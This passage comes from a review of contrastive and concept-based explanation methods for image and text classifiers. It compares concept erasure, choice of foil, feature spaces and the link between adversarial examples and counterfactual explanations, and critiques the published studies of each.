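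SpLiCE approximates $h$ by a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, with non-negative weights. To erase a concept, it sets that concept's weight to zero and adds up the rest. But the approximation loses whatever the concept vectors can't express, so $h$ changes even if nothing is erased. For VGG19, a widely used image network, the approximation alone often changed the prediction. Canizales and colleagues dropped SpLiCE for that network because they could no longer attribute a change in the prediction to erasing the concept.

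LEACE uses training images labelled for the presence of a concept. It finds the smallest transformation that removes all covariance between the vectors and the labels, which provably prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. This guarantee applies to the data as a whole, not to each image, and a non-linear classifier may still detect the concept. LEACE also needs a new transformation for every combination of concepts.

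### What the search found

Canizales and colleagues use three algorithms to find the sets. NaiveEnum tries single concepts, then pairs, but no larger sets. XpEnum uses the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets by proposing a set that shares a concept with every contrastive set found so far. If this set is sufficient, XpEnum shrinks it to a minimal one. Otherwise, the concepts left out form a contrastive set, which it shrinks instead. XpSatEnum takes the sets found for individual images and tests them on other images that the network treats in the same way, such as all the cars it recognises correctly.

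They applied these algorithms to five classifiers: CLIP itself, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19. The images showed either animals and objects or land seen from satellites. XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images with orthogonal erasure or SpLiCE. With LEACE, it often exceeded the ten-hour limit, and none of the algorithms found a sufficient set.

A single image can have many explanations. With orthogonal erasure, XpSatEnum found an average of 548 sufficient and 1,602 contrastive sets for each car that ResNet18 recognised. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, it found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image. One set from so many would reveal little, so Canizales and colleagues look for sets that recur across images.

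In each of the four image groups in Canizales and colleagues' main analysis, five or fewer sets of concepts were enough to give every image at least one explanation, using the best erasure method for that group. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did. When the researchers split a group in half at random, the most frequent explanations in the two halves usually overlapped, far more than they would by chance.

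The analysis included only images whose prediction changed when the whole vocabulary was erased, which makes the full coverage less impressive. The overlap between halves shows that the explanations are consistent, but a systematic error in the concept vectors would also appear in both.

Some explanations point to context. "Harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction "ship" for some images, and "forest" did the same for "deer". Others are baffling, such as the combination of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", which was one of the most common explanations for CLIP's correct recognition of ships. Canizales and colleagues had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each class. Most explanations contained mainly relevant concepts, but a substantial share mixed relevant and irrelevant ones.

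### Showing the concept in an image

An erased vector has no corresponding image, so a user sees the word "harbour" but not how the input image would have to differ to change the network's decision. Two methods from 2026 generate images that show this difference.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes a diffusion model with a built-in layer of named concepts. When the user switches on "smiling", for example, the model removes noise from the image guided by that concept, while a mask protects regions unrelated to the change. On photographs of faces, a separate classifier detected a smile after 97.9% of these edits, compared with 99.8% for an earlier method guided by a classifier, but the concept-based edits altered the pixels about a third less.

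The difference was much larger for beards on women, which are rare in the training photographs. The earlier method succeeded 75% of the time and the concept-based one 1.3%. The paper presents the low rate as consistency with the training data, and it does prevent some ugly images. But it is a serious defect for auditors who want to know how a classifier treats bearded women, because the method rarely produces the images they need. The concept layer belongs to the diffusion model, so the edits reflect what that model has learned about beards, not what the classifier has learned.

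*SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier itself in producing explanations. The classifier diagnoses microscope slides of tissue, which are so large that software first divides them into small tiles. A pretrained network turns each tile into 1,536 numbers, and the classifier combines the tiles of a slide into a diagnosis, giving some tiles more weight than others. To find concepts in these numbers without anyone labeling tiles in advance, Qin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 141 million tiles. It rewrites the 1,536 numbers as a list of 12,288, most of them close or equal to zero. Each position in the longer list is a candidate concept, and the ten tiles with the highest values at that position show what it might mean, such as gland formation.

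For a given fact and foil, SCALE picks the concept whose average strength in the training slides rises most from fact to foil. It then moves the codes of selected tiles towards the average code of that concept's ten example tiles. A diffusion model generates the new tissue, and the original classifier classifies the edited slide.

Qin and colleagues tested nine such changes on 134 slides. Changing about 6% of the tiles in healthy tissue was enough to bring the predicted probability of a colon tumour close to 1. Making a head and neck tumour without human papillomavirus look like one with the virus was harder. The predicted probability of the virus-positive class passed 0.5 only after they edited half the tiles, and reached about 0.7 when they edited them all. Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases without knowing which method had produced which image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they found SCALE's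 tissue more plausible than that of two simpler versions, and in 58 of 60 they judged it closer to the intended class than the original was.

The classifier clearly responds to the edited tissue, and pathologists recognise what has changed. It is less certain that the classifier responds to the selected concept in particular, because the average code of ten example tiles contains many other features. SCALE also uses the same concept for every slide with a given fact and foil, so it can't show when two slides received the same diagnosis for different reasons, which limits its faithfulness to the input.

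### When the vocabulary lacks the right word

A concept-based explanation can only use concepts on its list. None of CEM-MAF's 11 face attributes describes the shape of the mouth. When CEM-MAF edited a picture of an unsmiling man to make him smile, the mouth became wider, but the explanation was "high cheekbones". A user who read only the words would not learn that the mouth had changed.

Defenders of concept explanations can answer that we can measure how much a vocabulary misses. Canizales and colleagues erase every concept in the vocabulary and count how often the prediction changes. If it rarely does, the classifier must be using something the vocabulary doesn't cover. They started with about 13,000 common words, removed vague words and near-duplicates, and kept the concepts with the strongest average activation. Erasing 150 concepts changed CLIP's prediction for at least three-quarters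 of the images with each erasure method.

The test is better at identifying a poor vocabulary than at confirming a good one. Some vocabularies contain 300 concepts, and CLIP's space has only 512 dimensions. Erasing that many directions changes a vector so much that the prediction might change regardless of what the words meant. Repeating the test with 300 random directions would show how much of the effect depends on the concepts.

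### When the concept vector comes from another network

CLIP's vector for "horns" reflects how CLIP represents horns, and another classifier may represent them differently or not at all. Canizales and colleagues checked this with concept activation vectors learned from each classifier's own activations. When they mapped images into CLIP's space and back without erasing anything, the reading for horns fell from 0.77 to 0.65 for ResNet18 and from 0.99 to 0.44 for VGG19. VGG19's reading for wings also rose from almost 0 to 0.33. They suspect that the linear map is inadequate for the reduction from VGG19's 4,096 dimensions to CLIP's 512. VGG19 also had the least plausible explanations, which may therefore reflect the map more than the network.

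The objection is weakest when CLIP is itself the classifier, because it compares images with class vectors from the same text encoder. For other networks, the remedy is to take concepts from the network's own features. Abid and colleagues do this with labelled examples, and Qin and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts still depend on the pretrained network, which may represent some kinds of tissue poorly. But the classifier gets its information from the same network, so this limitation matters less for explaining the classifier than for studying the disease.

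*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) takes concepts directly from the 512 channels of one layer in a network that classifies teapots and vases. For a given teapot, it finds the vase with the most similar hidden vector. It scores each channel by its contribution to the prediction and keeps those that appear for only one of the two images. The explanation is that the object is a teapot and not a vase because it has certain concepts and lacks others.

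These features belong to the classifier, but they have no names. Someone has to look at example images and decide that a channel means "spout", and some channels may have no obvious name. The explanations are also long. The median explanation contained 17 concepts even for the channels that make up the top quarter of the total relevance, and about 100 for those in the bottom quarter. The paper concludes that relevant concepts give shorter explanations, but this follows largely from how it groups the channels, since it takes fewer strong contributions than weak ones to make up a quarter of the total.

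The explanations are also unstable. Turning the images upside down had little effect on explanation length, but random noise changed it significantly in every group. The paper's results show shorter explanations under noise, although its discussion describes them as longer. Length is a crude measure of stability, because every concept in an explanation can change while the number of concepts stays the same.

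### When erasing one concept changes another

Boats usually appear with water, so their vectors overlap, and weakening one tends to weaken the other. If erasing "water" changes a prediction, the cause may be the loss of "boat". Canizales and colleagues ran one check on images that showed wheels but no ears. Erasing "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapping the result back lowered the classifier's own reading for wheels from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered it to 0.84. Erasing "wheels" therefore left most of the reading in place, and most of the drop had little to do with which concept was erased.

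Orthogonal erasure is meant to prevent such side effects by preserving the other dot products. But Canizales and colleagues define the strength of a concept as a cosine, which also depends on the length of the vector. In the two-dimensional example above, the cosine for "boat" falls from 0.99 to 0.80 even though its dot product stays at 1.4. A space with hundreds of dimensions leaves more room to protect the other concepts, but that room shrinks as the number of concepts grows. Testing whether one concept is sufficient requires erasing all the others at once, which probably moves the vector far from that of any real image.

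Qin and colleagues had a similar problem. Changing a single position in the sparse code often produced unrelated changes or visible flaws in the tissue, so they moved towards the whole average code and let related features change together. This makes sense if a concept such as gland formation consists of several features, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Overlap between concepts may come from the network rather than from a fault in the method. A network trained only on images of boats on water may not represent the two separately, and an explanation that separated them would then misdescribe the network. Users need to know whether the overlap lies in the network or in the erasure, and changing the input can help them find out. For example, if erasure suggests that a classifier recognises ships by their harbours, a developer can run it on photographs of ships at sea and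 of empty harbours, without erasing anything.

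## Whether the feature space or the choice of foil decides which features are selected

Testing whether the foil or the feature space decides which features an explanation selects requires changing one while holding the other fixed. Several groups have changed only the foil, but few have changed only the feature space. The most useful results of the second kind come from Jacovi and colleagues.

### Adding a foil to an ordinary heat map

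Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, start from an objection to explaining a single class's score. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all the scores equally and leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged. But it changes each feature's contribution to any one score, though not its contribution to the difference between two scores.

They therefore subtract a weighted average of the other classes' feature scores. If $\phi_k$ is a feature's score for class $k$ and $s_k$ is the classifier's score for that class, the contrastive version is

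$$\phi_{\text{fact}} - \sum_{k \neq \text{fact}} \alpha_k\, \phi_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j \neq \text{fact}} e^{s_j}}.$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the probability that class $k$ would have if the fact were ruled out, so the most probable foils count most. In the toy classifier, surgeon gets a weight of 0.97 and accountant 0.03, so the result is almost the same as an explanation of why the classifier predicted dentist rather than surgeon.

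For methods based on gradients, this is equivalent to explaining the fact's probability instead of its score. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_{\text{fact}} = p_{\text{fact}}(1 - p_{\text{fact}})\Big(\nabla s_{\text{fact}} - \sum_{k \neq \text{fact}} \alpha_k \nabla s_k\Big),$$

and the factor in front is the same for every feature. A gradient method that explains a probability is therefore already contrastive, even if nobody has named a foil. Wang and Wang complain that researchers and popular software often treat the two quantities as interchangeable.

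They tested the idea on five collections of similar classes: birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars. For each image where the runner-up class had a probability above 10%, they made an ordinary and a contrastive heat map from the same layer of the same network. They then blurred everything except the regions marked as evidence for a class, or everything except the regions marked as evidence against it. The table shows that class's average share of the top two classes' combined probability, for the birds and Grad-CAM.

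| | Original image | Favourable regions kept, ordinary map | Favourable regions kept, contrastive map | Unfavourable regions kept, ordinary map | Unfavourable regions kept, contrastive map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Runner-up | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Keeping only the regions that count against the runner-up should lower its share. With the ordinary map, its share rose from 0.29 to 0.42, and it also rose on the other four datasets. The ordinary map marks regions that matter to both birds, so it doesn't reliably show what separates them. Both maps used the same layer, so the improvement comes from the contrast alone. The size of the improvement is less informative, because the test measures the relative probability of the two classes, which is close to the quantity the contrastive map explains.

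Wang and Wang also worked in the raw input space, slightly changing the pixels of 50,000 photographs in the direction each explanation indicated. The contrastive gradient raised the target class's probability most in all nine networks. This result is almost guaranteed, because the contrastive gradient is the gradient of that probability.

### Choosing the right rival

When a photograph contains more than one object, the second-ranked class can be the wrong foil. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses a picture whose top classes, according to a classifier, are cello (84%), acoustic guitar (8%), banjo (4%), violin (2%) and electric guitar (1%). The guitar labels refer to a different part of the picture. Violin ranks fourth, but it is the only other label for the same object as cello. The contrast between cello and violin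 highlights the bottom of the instrument's body, which is large on a cello.

To find such rivals, Xie and colleagues run the classifier on its training images, list the top labels for each, and group labels that often appear together. They call these groups confusion clusters. Hare and wood rabbit form one cluster. Mouse and computer keyboard, which look nothing alike but often appear in the same photograph, form another. The explanation first contrasts each cluster with the other clusters to locate the object, then contrasts each class with the rest of its cluster inside that region.

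They evaluated the heat maps on 10,000 photographs by deleting the highlighted pixels. Their score rises if the deletion makes the class less probable and the rest of its cluster more probable, and falls if the map highlights too many pixels. These are the scores for the network ResNet50, multiplied by 100.

| Method behind the heat maps | No contrast | Contrast with all other top classes | Contrast within the cluster |
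|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 6.84 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| RISE | 8.19 | 8.35 | 8.97 |

Contrasting a class with its closest rivals helped a good deal more than contrasting it with everything else, which hardly helped. The last column has an advantage in this evaluation because every map is scored on the contrast within the cluster.

The rows allow a rough comparison with the effect of changing the features. Grad-CAM builds its map from hidden activations, whereas RISE masks parts of the image and observes the output. Switching from Grad-CAM to RISE without any foil improved the score by 1.35, and adding well-chosen foils to Grad-CAM improved it by 1.37. On a second network, the two gains were 1.12 and 1.08. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and RISE highlights fewer pixels, which improves the score. The similar gains show that the choice of method can matter as much as the foil,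 but not that the feature space is the reason.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, also dispute the score itself. They object that it multiplies probabilities, which can penalise a good map when the foil starts with a low probability, and that its threshold for a highlighted pixel suits some kinds of map better than others. They instead measure the difference between two probabilities as pixels are removed. The method IIA came first on their measure and third on that of Xie and colleagues. Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence against the older measure, but three of them had helped to develop IIA. Their results can't show whether naming a foil helps, because they adapted each explanation method to the question being asked and did not compare it with its ordinary version on the new measures.

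Xie and colleagues also showed 120 students two heat maps of the same image and asked them to match each map to one of two labels. Half were postgraduates on a machine-learning course and half were first-year undergraduates. With ordinary maps, the postgraduates were right 45% of the time, no better than guessing. They were right 57% of the time with an earlier contrastive method and 83% with the two-stage one. The undergraduates scored 40%, 51% and 75%.

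This is partly due to how the maps are computed. When a cluster has two classes, each map keeps only the pixels where its own class scores higher, so the two maps can't overlap. Participants also had to match each map to its class, which depends on whether the highlighted features fit their own idea of the classes. In one example, the two-stage map for "ambulance" highlights a red cross and the map for "police van" does not. If the classifier had used less familiar features to distinguish them, the task would have been harder, even if the maps were accurate.

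### One word, many foils

The evidence that the foil affects which features an explanation selects is stronger for language models, because a single prediction has tens of thousands of foils. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig used frequent words as facts and paired each with 10,000 foils. They explained every pair over 500 sentences and grouped the foils with similar explanations. Foils that required the same grammatical distinction tended to fall into the same group. When the fact was "he", one group was "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". When it was "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian" and "English". Both of these groups had the same fact and input words, so the difference between their explanations came from the foils.

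They also checked whether the explanations ranked the right words highly. In "Katherine can't help ___", "Katherine" is the word that should decide between "herself" and "himself". They ranked the input words by score and recorded one divided by the rank of the first correct word, so 1 is perfect. For GPT-2, an early language model, adding the foil raised the average on sentences of this type from 0.47 to 0.79 with the gradient method.

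For "Phillip was lifting this ___", where "this" requires "mouse" rather than "mice", the same change lowered the average from 0.98 to 0.51. The ordinary method tends to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction. Here that word happens to be the evidence, so the method is right, but for a poor reason. Yin and Neubig found that, in most cases, the benefit of a foil grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

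In their user study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Adding the foil raised accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with the gradient method and from 63.1% to 64.6% with erasure. These gains are small, and the combined effect only just reached statistical significance. Students' opinions changed more than their accuracy. They called 46.5% of the ordinary erasure explanations useful, compared with 64.9% of the contrastive ones.

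A classifier with far fewer classes can show the same effect. Jacovi and colleagues examined a biography of a medical student that their classifier had labelled "physician" when the correct label was "surgeon". Masking "top medicine" had the largest effect when no foil was specified, but "patients died" became the most important phrase when the foil was "surgeon". Surgeons study medicine too, so "top medicine" does little to distinguish the two occupations.

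### When a foil makes little difference

Selected examples can exaggerate how often this happens. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared ordinary and contrastive word scores across whole datasets, using three sizes each of the language models RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. On biographies from five medical occupations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. On film reviews classed only as positive or negative, it was above 0.99 for the RoBERTa model they tested.

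A property of the final layer helps to explain this pattern. Training from small random weights tends to leave the weight vectors of all $K$ classes adding up to roughly zero, because each step that raises some of them lowers the others by the same total. When the sum is exactly zero,

$$w_{\text{fact}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} (w_{\text{fact}} - w_k).$$

An ordinary explanation is then the average of the contrasts with every class. With two classes, it is half of the only contrast, so both rank the features identically. With five, each foil still has a substantial share of the average, but with the 1,000 classes of a large image dataset, the one confusing foil has almost none. T5 fits the pattern too, because it writes its answer as text and so chooses from a whole vocabulary. The formula also explains why Wang and Wang found that subtracting the plain average of the other 199 bird classes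 left a heat map almost unchanged.

The classifier's certainty also matters. For RoBERTa, Eberle and colleagues found that the two kinds of explanation were more alike when the top class was well ahead of the runner-up, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.73. This resolves much of the apparent conflict with the image studies, which focused on close rivals. Eberle and colleagues suggest that datasets with hundreds of similar labels could give different results.

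They also tested whether people explain contrastively. In 100 biographies, annotators marked the words that answered either an ordinary question, such as "why is this person described as a surgeon?", or a contrastive one, such as "why a surgeon rather than a physician?" They marked about eight words for the ordinary question and four for the contrastive one. Apart from this difference in length, annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as those who answered the same one. The models' contrastive word scores matched the contrastive human answers no better than their ordinary scores did. Across all the occupations, agreement differed by at most 0.06 in most cases.

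Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. But they weakened the comparison by telling the contrastive group to leave out words that also fitted the foil. That instruction would shorten answers however people normally explain things. To compare the models with people, they also kept only each model's highest-scoring words, as many as the annotators had marked, which discards any change in the order or size of the scores.

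### The same factor in two feature spaces

Jacovi and colleagues studied classifiers that read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Such classifiers often predict entailment when every content word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The researchers erased the linear traces of this overlap from the hidden representation and measured $\delta$, the drop in the fact's share relative to the foil. With entailment as the fact, $\delta$ was 0.433 when the foil was neutral and 0.006 when the foil was contradiction.

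Both measurements used the same concept and layer, so the difference came from the foil. The classifier's predictions suggest why. When the words overlapped, it chose neutral only 6% of the time but contradiction 29% of the time, close to the one-third expected if overlap had no bearing on contradiction.

For negation, the feature space mattered more. Erasing negation from the hidden layer had been inconclusive, but rewriting 180 hypotheses by hand to include a word such as "not" shifted the classifier towards contradiction, by 0.195 relative to entailment and 0.051 relative to neutral. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the last layer no longer holds negation in a form that a linear method can detect. A developer who looked only at that layer might conclude that negation did not matter. But rewriting is a less controlled test because it changes other words too, as when a couple "touching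 each other" became "not far away from each other".

Jacovi and colleagues erased gender from the hidden representation of their 27-occupation classifier and, in a separate experiment, masked the names and pronouns in the biographies. Two pairs of occupations appear in both sets of published results, which allows a comparison of effect sizes.

| Fact over foil | Gender erased from the hidden layer | Names and pronouns masked in the text |
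|---|---|---|
| Paralegal over attorney | 0.804 | 0.105 |
| Nurse over physician | 0.084 | 0.035 |

Whichever way the researchers remove gender, it matters most for attorney among the foils for "paralegal", and for physician among the foils for "nurse". But the effect for paralegal and attorney is almost eight times as large in the hidden layer, and larger than for any other pair of occupations. On average, paralegal's share of the two classes' combined probability fell below 0.2, so attorney became the clear favourite.

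The two numbers measure the removal of different things. The erasure method repeatedly finds and removes directions in the hidden space that predict gender, until a linear classifier can find no more. In this dataset, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men, so anything that distinguishes the two jobs also helps predict gender, and erasure can remove it too.

Suppose a classifier prefers paralegal to attorney by 4 points. Pronouns contribute 1 point, a description of the person's duties contributes 5, and everything else contributes −2. Masking the pronouns lowers the margin to 3, which gives a $\delta$ of 0.03. If duties also predict gender, erasure may remove both contributions and leave a margin of −2. The $\delta$ is then 0.86, even though the classifier relies on pronouns to the same extent in both cases.

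Masking has the opposite weakness, since it leaves other clues to gender in the text, such as the name of a women's college. It can also remove too much, because surnames may suggest ethnicity. A fairer comparison would erase gender from the hidden representations of biographies whose names and pronouns had already been masked. Any remaining effect would come from other clues and from correlated information about the job.

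### Why a sparse latent change can alter the whole input

Changing the feature space also changes what counts as a short explanation. A small step in one latent coordinate changes the input by roughly a multiple of one column of the decoder's Jacobian $J$, and each non-zero entry in that column corresponds to an input feature that changes. A coordinate that controls the slant of a handwritten digit affects pixels along every stroke, so its column has many non-zero entries.

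A search that favours few latent changes may even choose the less sparse input change. Take a decoder with two coordinates and four output features:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first latent coordinate by 1 changes all four input features. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 changes only the last feature. The second explanation is therefore twice as long as the first in latent coordinates, but a quarter as long in input features.

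The number of latent coordinates that change can also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. In many variational autoencoders, the coordinates are assumed to follow a normal distribution that is the same in every direction. Rotating the axes and adjusting the decoder to match would leave the model's images and their probabilities unchanged, but a change along one old axis would now involve several new ones. Counting latent coordinates is informative only if each coordinate has its own meaning, as in the models that Luss and colleagues trained for skin lesions.

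A latent search can still keep the input change sparse by penalising changes in the decoded input or by using a mask to protect most of the image.

Hidden representations have the same problem. A hidden-layer explanation can't be sparser than a single contrastive direction, but the position of $h$ along that direction may depend on every word in a biography. In the bird experiment, Wang and Wang stretched heat maps of 14 × 14 cells over images of 224 × 224 pixels, so one selected cell covers about 256 pixels.

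A foil can shorten an explanation without changing its units. In the cello example, the ordinary map had 12,402 pixels with at least half the maximum score, and the contrast with violin had 2,377. The counts are comparable because both are of pixels in the same image. But a foil does not always shorten the explanation. On the medical biographies, Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive scores were about as spread out as ordinary ones for every model except T5.

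### Which explanations separate the classes

An explanation is discriminative if it identifies what separates the fact from the foil. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested a basic requirement for this by measuring how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped between heat maps for a network's top two classes on the same image. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. Grad-CAM failed on three of four networks, although it uses hidden features. Their own method, which removes the part of the fact's gradient shared with commonly confused classes, passed on all four.

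On the fourth network, DenseNet, all six methods passed when they used the last convolutional layer. Williamson and colleagues then repeated the test at a normalisation layer closer to the output, where far more of the network's channels were active, and four of the six failed. The network and the method for choosing the two classes had not changed, so the choice of layer determined whether these maps differed. CASE passed at both layers, as did ScoreCAM, which has no explicit foil.

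Low overlap is a weak standard, because two random maps would pass it easily. Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the highlighted pixels and measured how far confidence in the predicted class fell. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on every network, and on one of them two other methods did better. But this test tracks only the predicted class, so it can't show whether the pixels separate that class from its rival. Masking a region that both classes depend on may lower confidence the most.

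Removing what two classes share is also different from explaining the gap between their scores. In the toy classifier, CASE's projection would give "clinic" a score of 1.2 for dentist against surgeon, although the word contributes nothing to the gap.

The effect of the contrast itself is easier to isolate in text classifiers. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) describes a method that scores words by comparing a text's hidden activations with those of reference texts. With the feature space unchanged, the scores were best when the references came from other classes, worse when they were chosen at random, and worst when they came from the same class.

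Grad-CAM's failures show that working in a hidden layer is not enough to make an explanation discriminative. It is not necessary either, since Yin and Neubig separated "he" from "she" using scores for the input words. When two classes share many features, the explanation has to compare them directly. The feature space still affects how large a factor's influence appears and whether the method can detect it at all, so a developer who finds no effect of negation or gender in one layer should repeat the test on the input before ruling it out.

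## Whether an imperceptible change to the input is a faithful explanation

Searching for pixel changes that alter an ordinary classifier's prediction often produces an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to people but gets a different label. The first section described one such image, a near-copy of a nine that a network confidently classified as a seven. It is valid and very close to the original, so it meets the usual requirements for a counterfactual. But nobody who compares the two images will learn why the network chose nine rather than seven.

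Researchers disagree about whether this makes it a bad explanation. Some think the picture accurately shows what the network responds to, even if that looks odd to people. Others think an explanation has to use features that mean something to the person who asked.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The best evidence for the first view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it is correlated with the label:

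$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A feature is non-robust if it passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

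To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took a standard set of small photographs and picked a random new class for each one. They changed its pixels imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier predicted the new class, then relabelled the photograph to match. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new classifier trained on these photographs was accurate on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The imperceptible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class in unaltered photographs.

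Ilyas and colleagues conclude that methods that force explanations to look sensible hide features the classifier relies on. They argue that whether an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people depends on how the classifier was trained.

Their experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate adversarial examples that use patterns in the data from those that exploit a weakness of one particular network. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. If an adversarial image also changes the copies' output, it probably uses a pattern that all the networks learned. If the copies' output hardly changes, the image probably exploits a weakness that only the original network has.

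The two kinds behave differently when the image changes slightly. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, images from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time. Images designed not to affect the copies kept theirs only 4% of the time, and 86% reverted to the original label. Blind spots were common among the weakest attacks, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that works, so it probably finds blind spots especially often.

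An adversarial example that exploits a blind spot can be faithful to what the classifier computes for this image, but it reveals little about what the classifier has learned from its training data. A developer could check whether a counterfactual depends on such a blind spot by running it on a few retrained copies of the classifier.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with features people recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than the perturbations make them look.

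### Whether the features have to mean something

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that a counterfactual search and an adversarial attack solve the same problem. Wachter and colleagues had given two reasons for treating the results differently: most attacks use a distance measure that spreads tiny changes over many pixels, and the resulting images could not occur in the real world.

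Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Earlier research showed that changing a single pixel is usually enough to make a network misclassify an image. That change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images have also fooled classifiers after researchers printed them and photographed the prints, so they can occur in the real world.

They think the difference lies in what the features mean. A loan applicant understands "income", but the redness of one pixel does not help anyone understand why a network saw a building. For images, they imagine an explanation based on the network's hidden features, in which the network might have labelled a picture "building" because a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". They admit that this is contrived, because many neurons have no clear meaning, such as one researchers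 found that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

This argument is about whether people can understand an explanation, not whether the explanation is accurate. Browne and Swift can be right that an imperceptible change explains nothing to a person, even if Ilyas and colleagues are right that it reflects what the network has learned. The explanation in the hubcap example is easy to understand, but it is wrong if the neuron also responds to something else.

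Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that meaningful features do not rule out adversarial examples. In his example, a loan applicant fools the classifier into approving her by claiming to have two more pets than she has, even though the number of pets is a feature everyone understands.

Freiesleben draws the line elsewhere. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$, he defines a counterfactual as the closest input with a different prediction:

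$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

An adversarial example only has to be within some chosen distance $\varepsilon$, but the classifier must get it wrong:

$$d(x, x') < \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad f(x') \neq \text{the true label of } x'.$$

A classifier that never made mistakes would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing under different names.

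He also explains why searches over images so often find mistakes. Real images from different classes are far apart, so the nearest image with a different prediction is probably unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier is unreliable there. This happens less often with tabular data, which has fewer features and simpler relationships between them.

By these definitions, the near-copy of the nine is adversarial, because it still shows a nine. It is also a counterfactual if no closer image changes the prediction. The realistic seven produced by REVISE, which searches a generative latent space, is not adversarial if people agree that it shows a seven. But it is too far from the original to be a counterfactual in this strict sense.

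Freiesleben insists that a counterfactual stay close to the original input because unnecessary changes look like causes of the decision. If a counterfactual for a rejected loan application also changes the applicant's gender, the applicant will think gender mattered, even if the bank would have approved the loan without that change.

Freiesleben's definitions still don't make the near-copy a good explanation. He requires a counterfactual *explanation* to present the counterfactual in a way that people can understand, and two pictures that look identical don't do that. Which input counts as closest also depends on the measure of distance, and he leaves open whether a better measure would lead to fewer adversarial examples.

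### How similar the methods are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the methods mathematically. They approximate the classifier near the input by a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. A search like that of Wachter and colleagues, with target score $s$ and a weight $\lambda$ on squared distance, then changes the input by

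$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lambda + \|w\|^2}\, w.$$

DeepFool, a well-known attack, changes it by

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

With the target score at the boundary ($s = 0$), the first formula becomes the second as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The paper instead gives a non-zero value of $\lambda$, which is inconsistent with its own formula. Mirror-CFE also takes the shortest path to the boundary, but in the hidden layer.

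Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare C-CHVAE, which searches the latent space of an autoencoder, with an attack that uses a generative model to make adversarial examples look natural. If both use the same generator and no features are fixed, the two methods solve the same problem.

They then tested the methods on tables of census, credit and criminal justice data, ranking the features by how each method changed them. For a neural network trained on the criminal justice data, the rankings from the Wachter-style search and DeepFool had a correlation of 0.97, and those from C-CHVAE and the latent attack 1.00. The correlation between C-CHVAE and DeepFool was only 0.65. The rankings therefore depended more on the space a method searched than on whether its inventors meant it to explain or attack the classifier.

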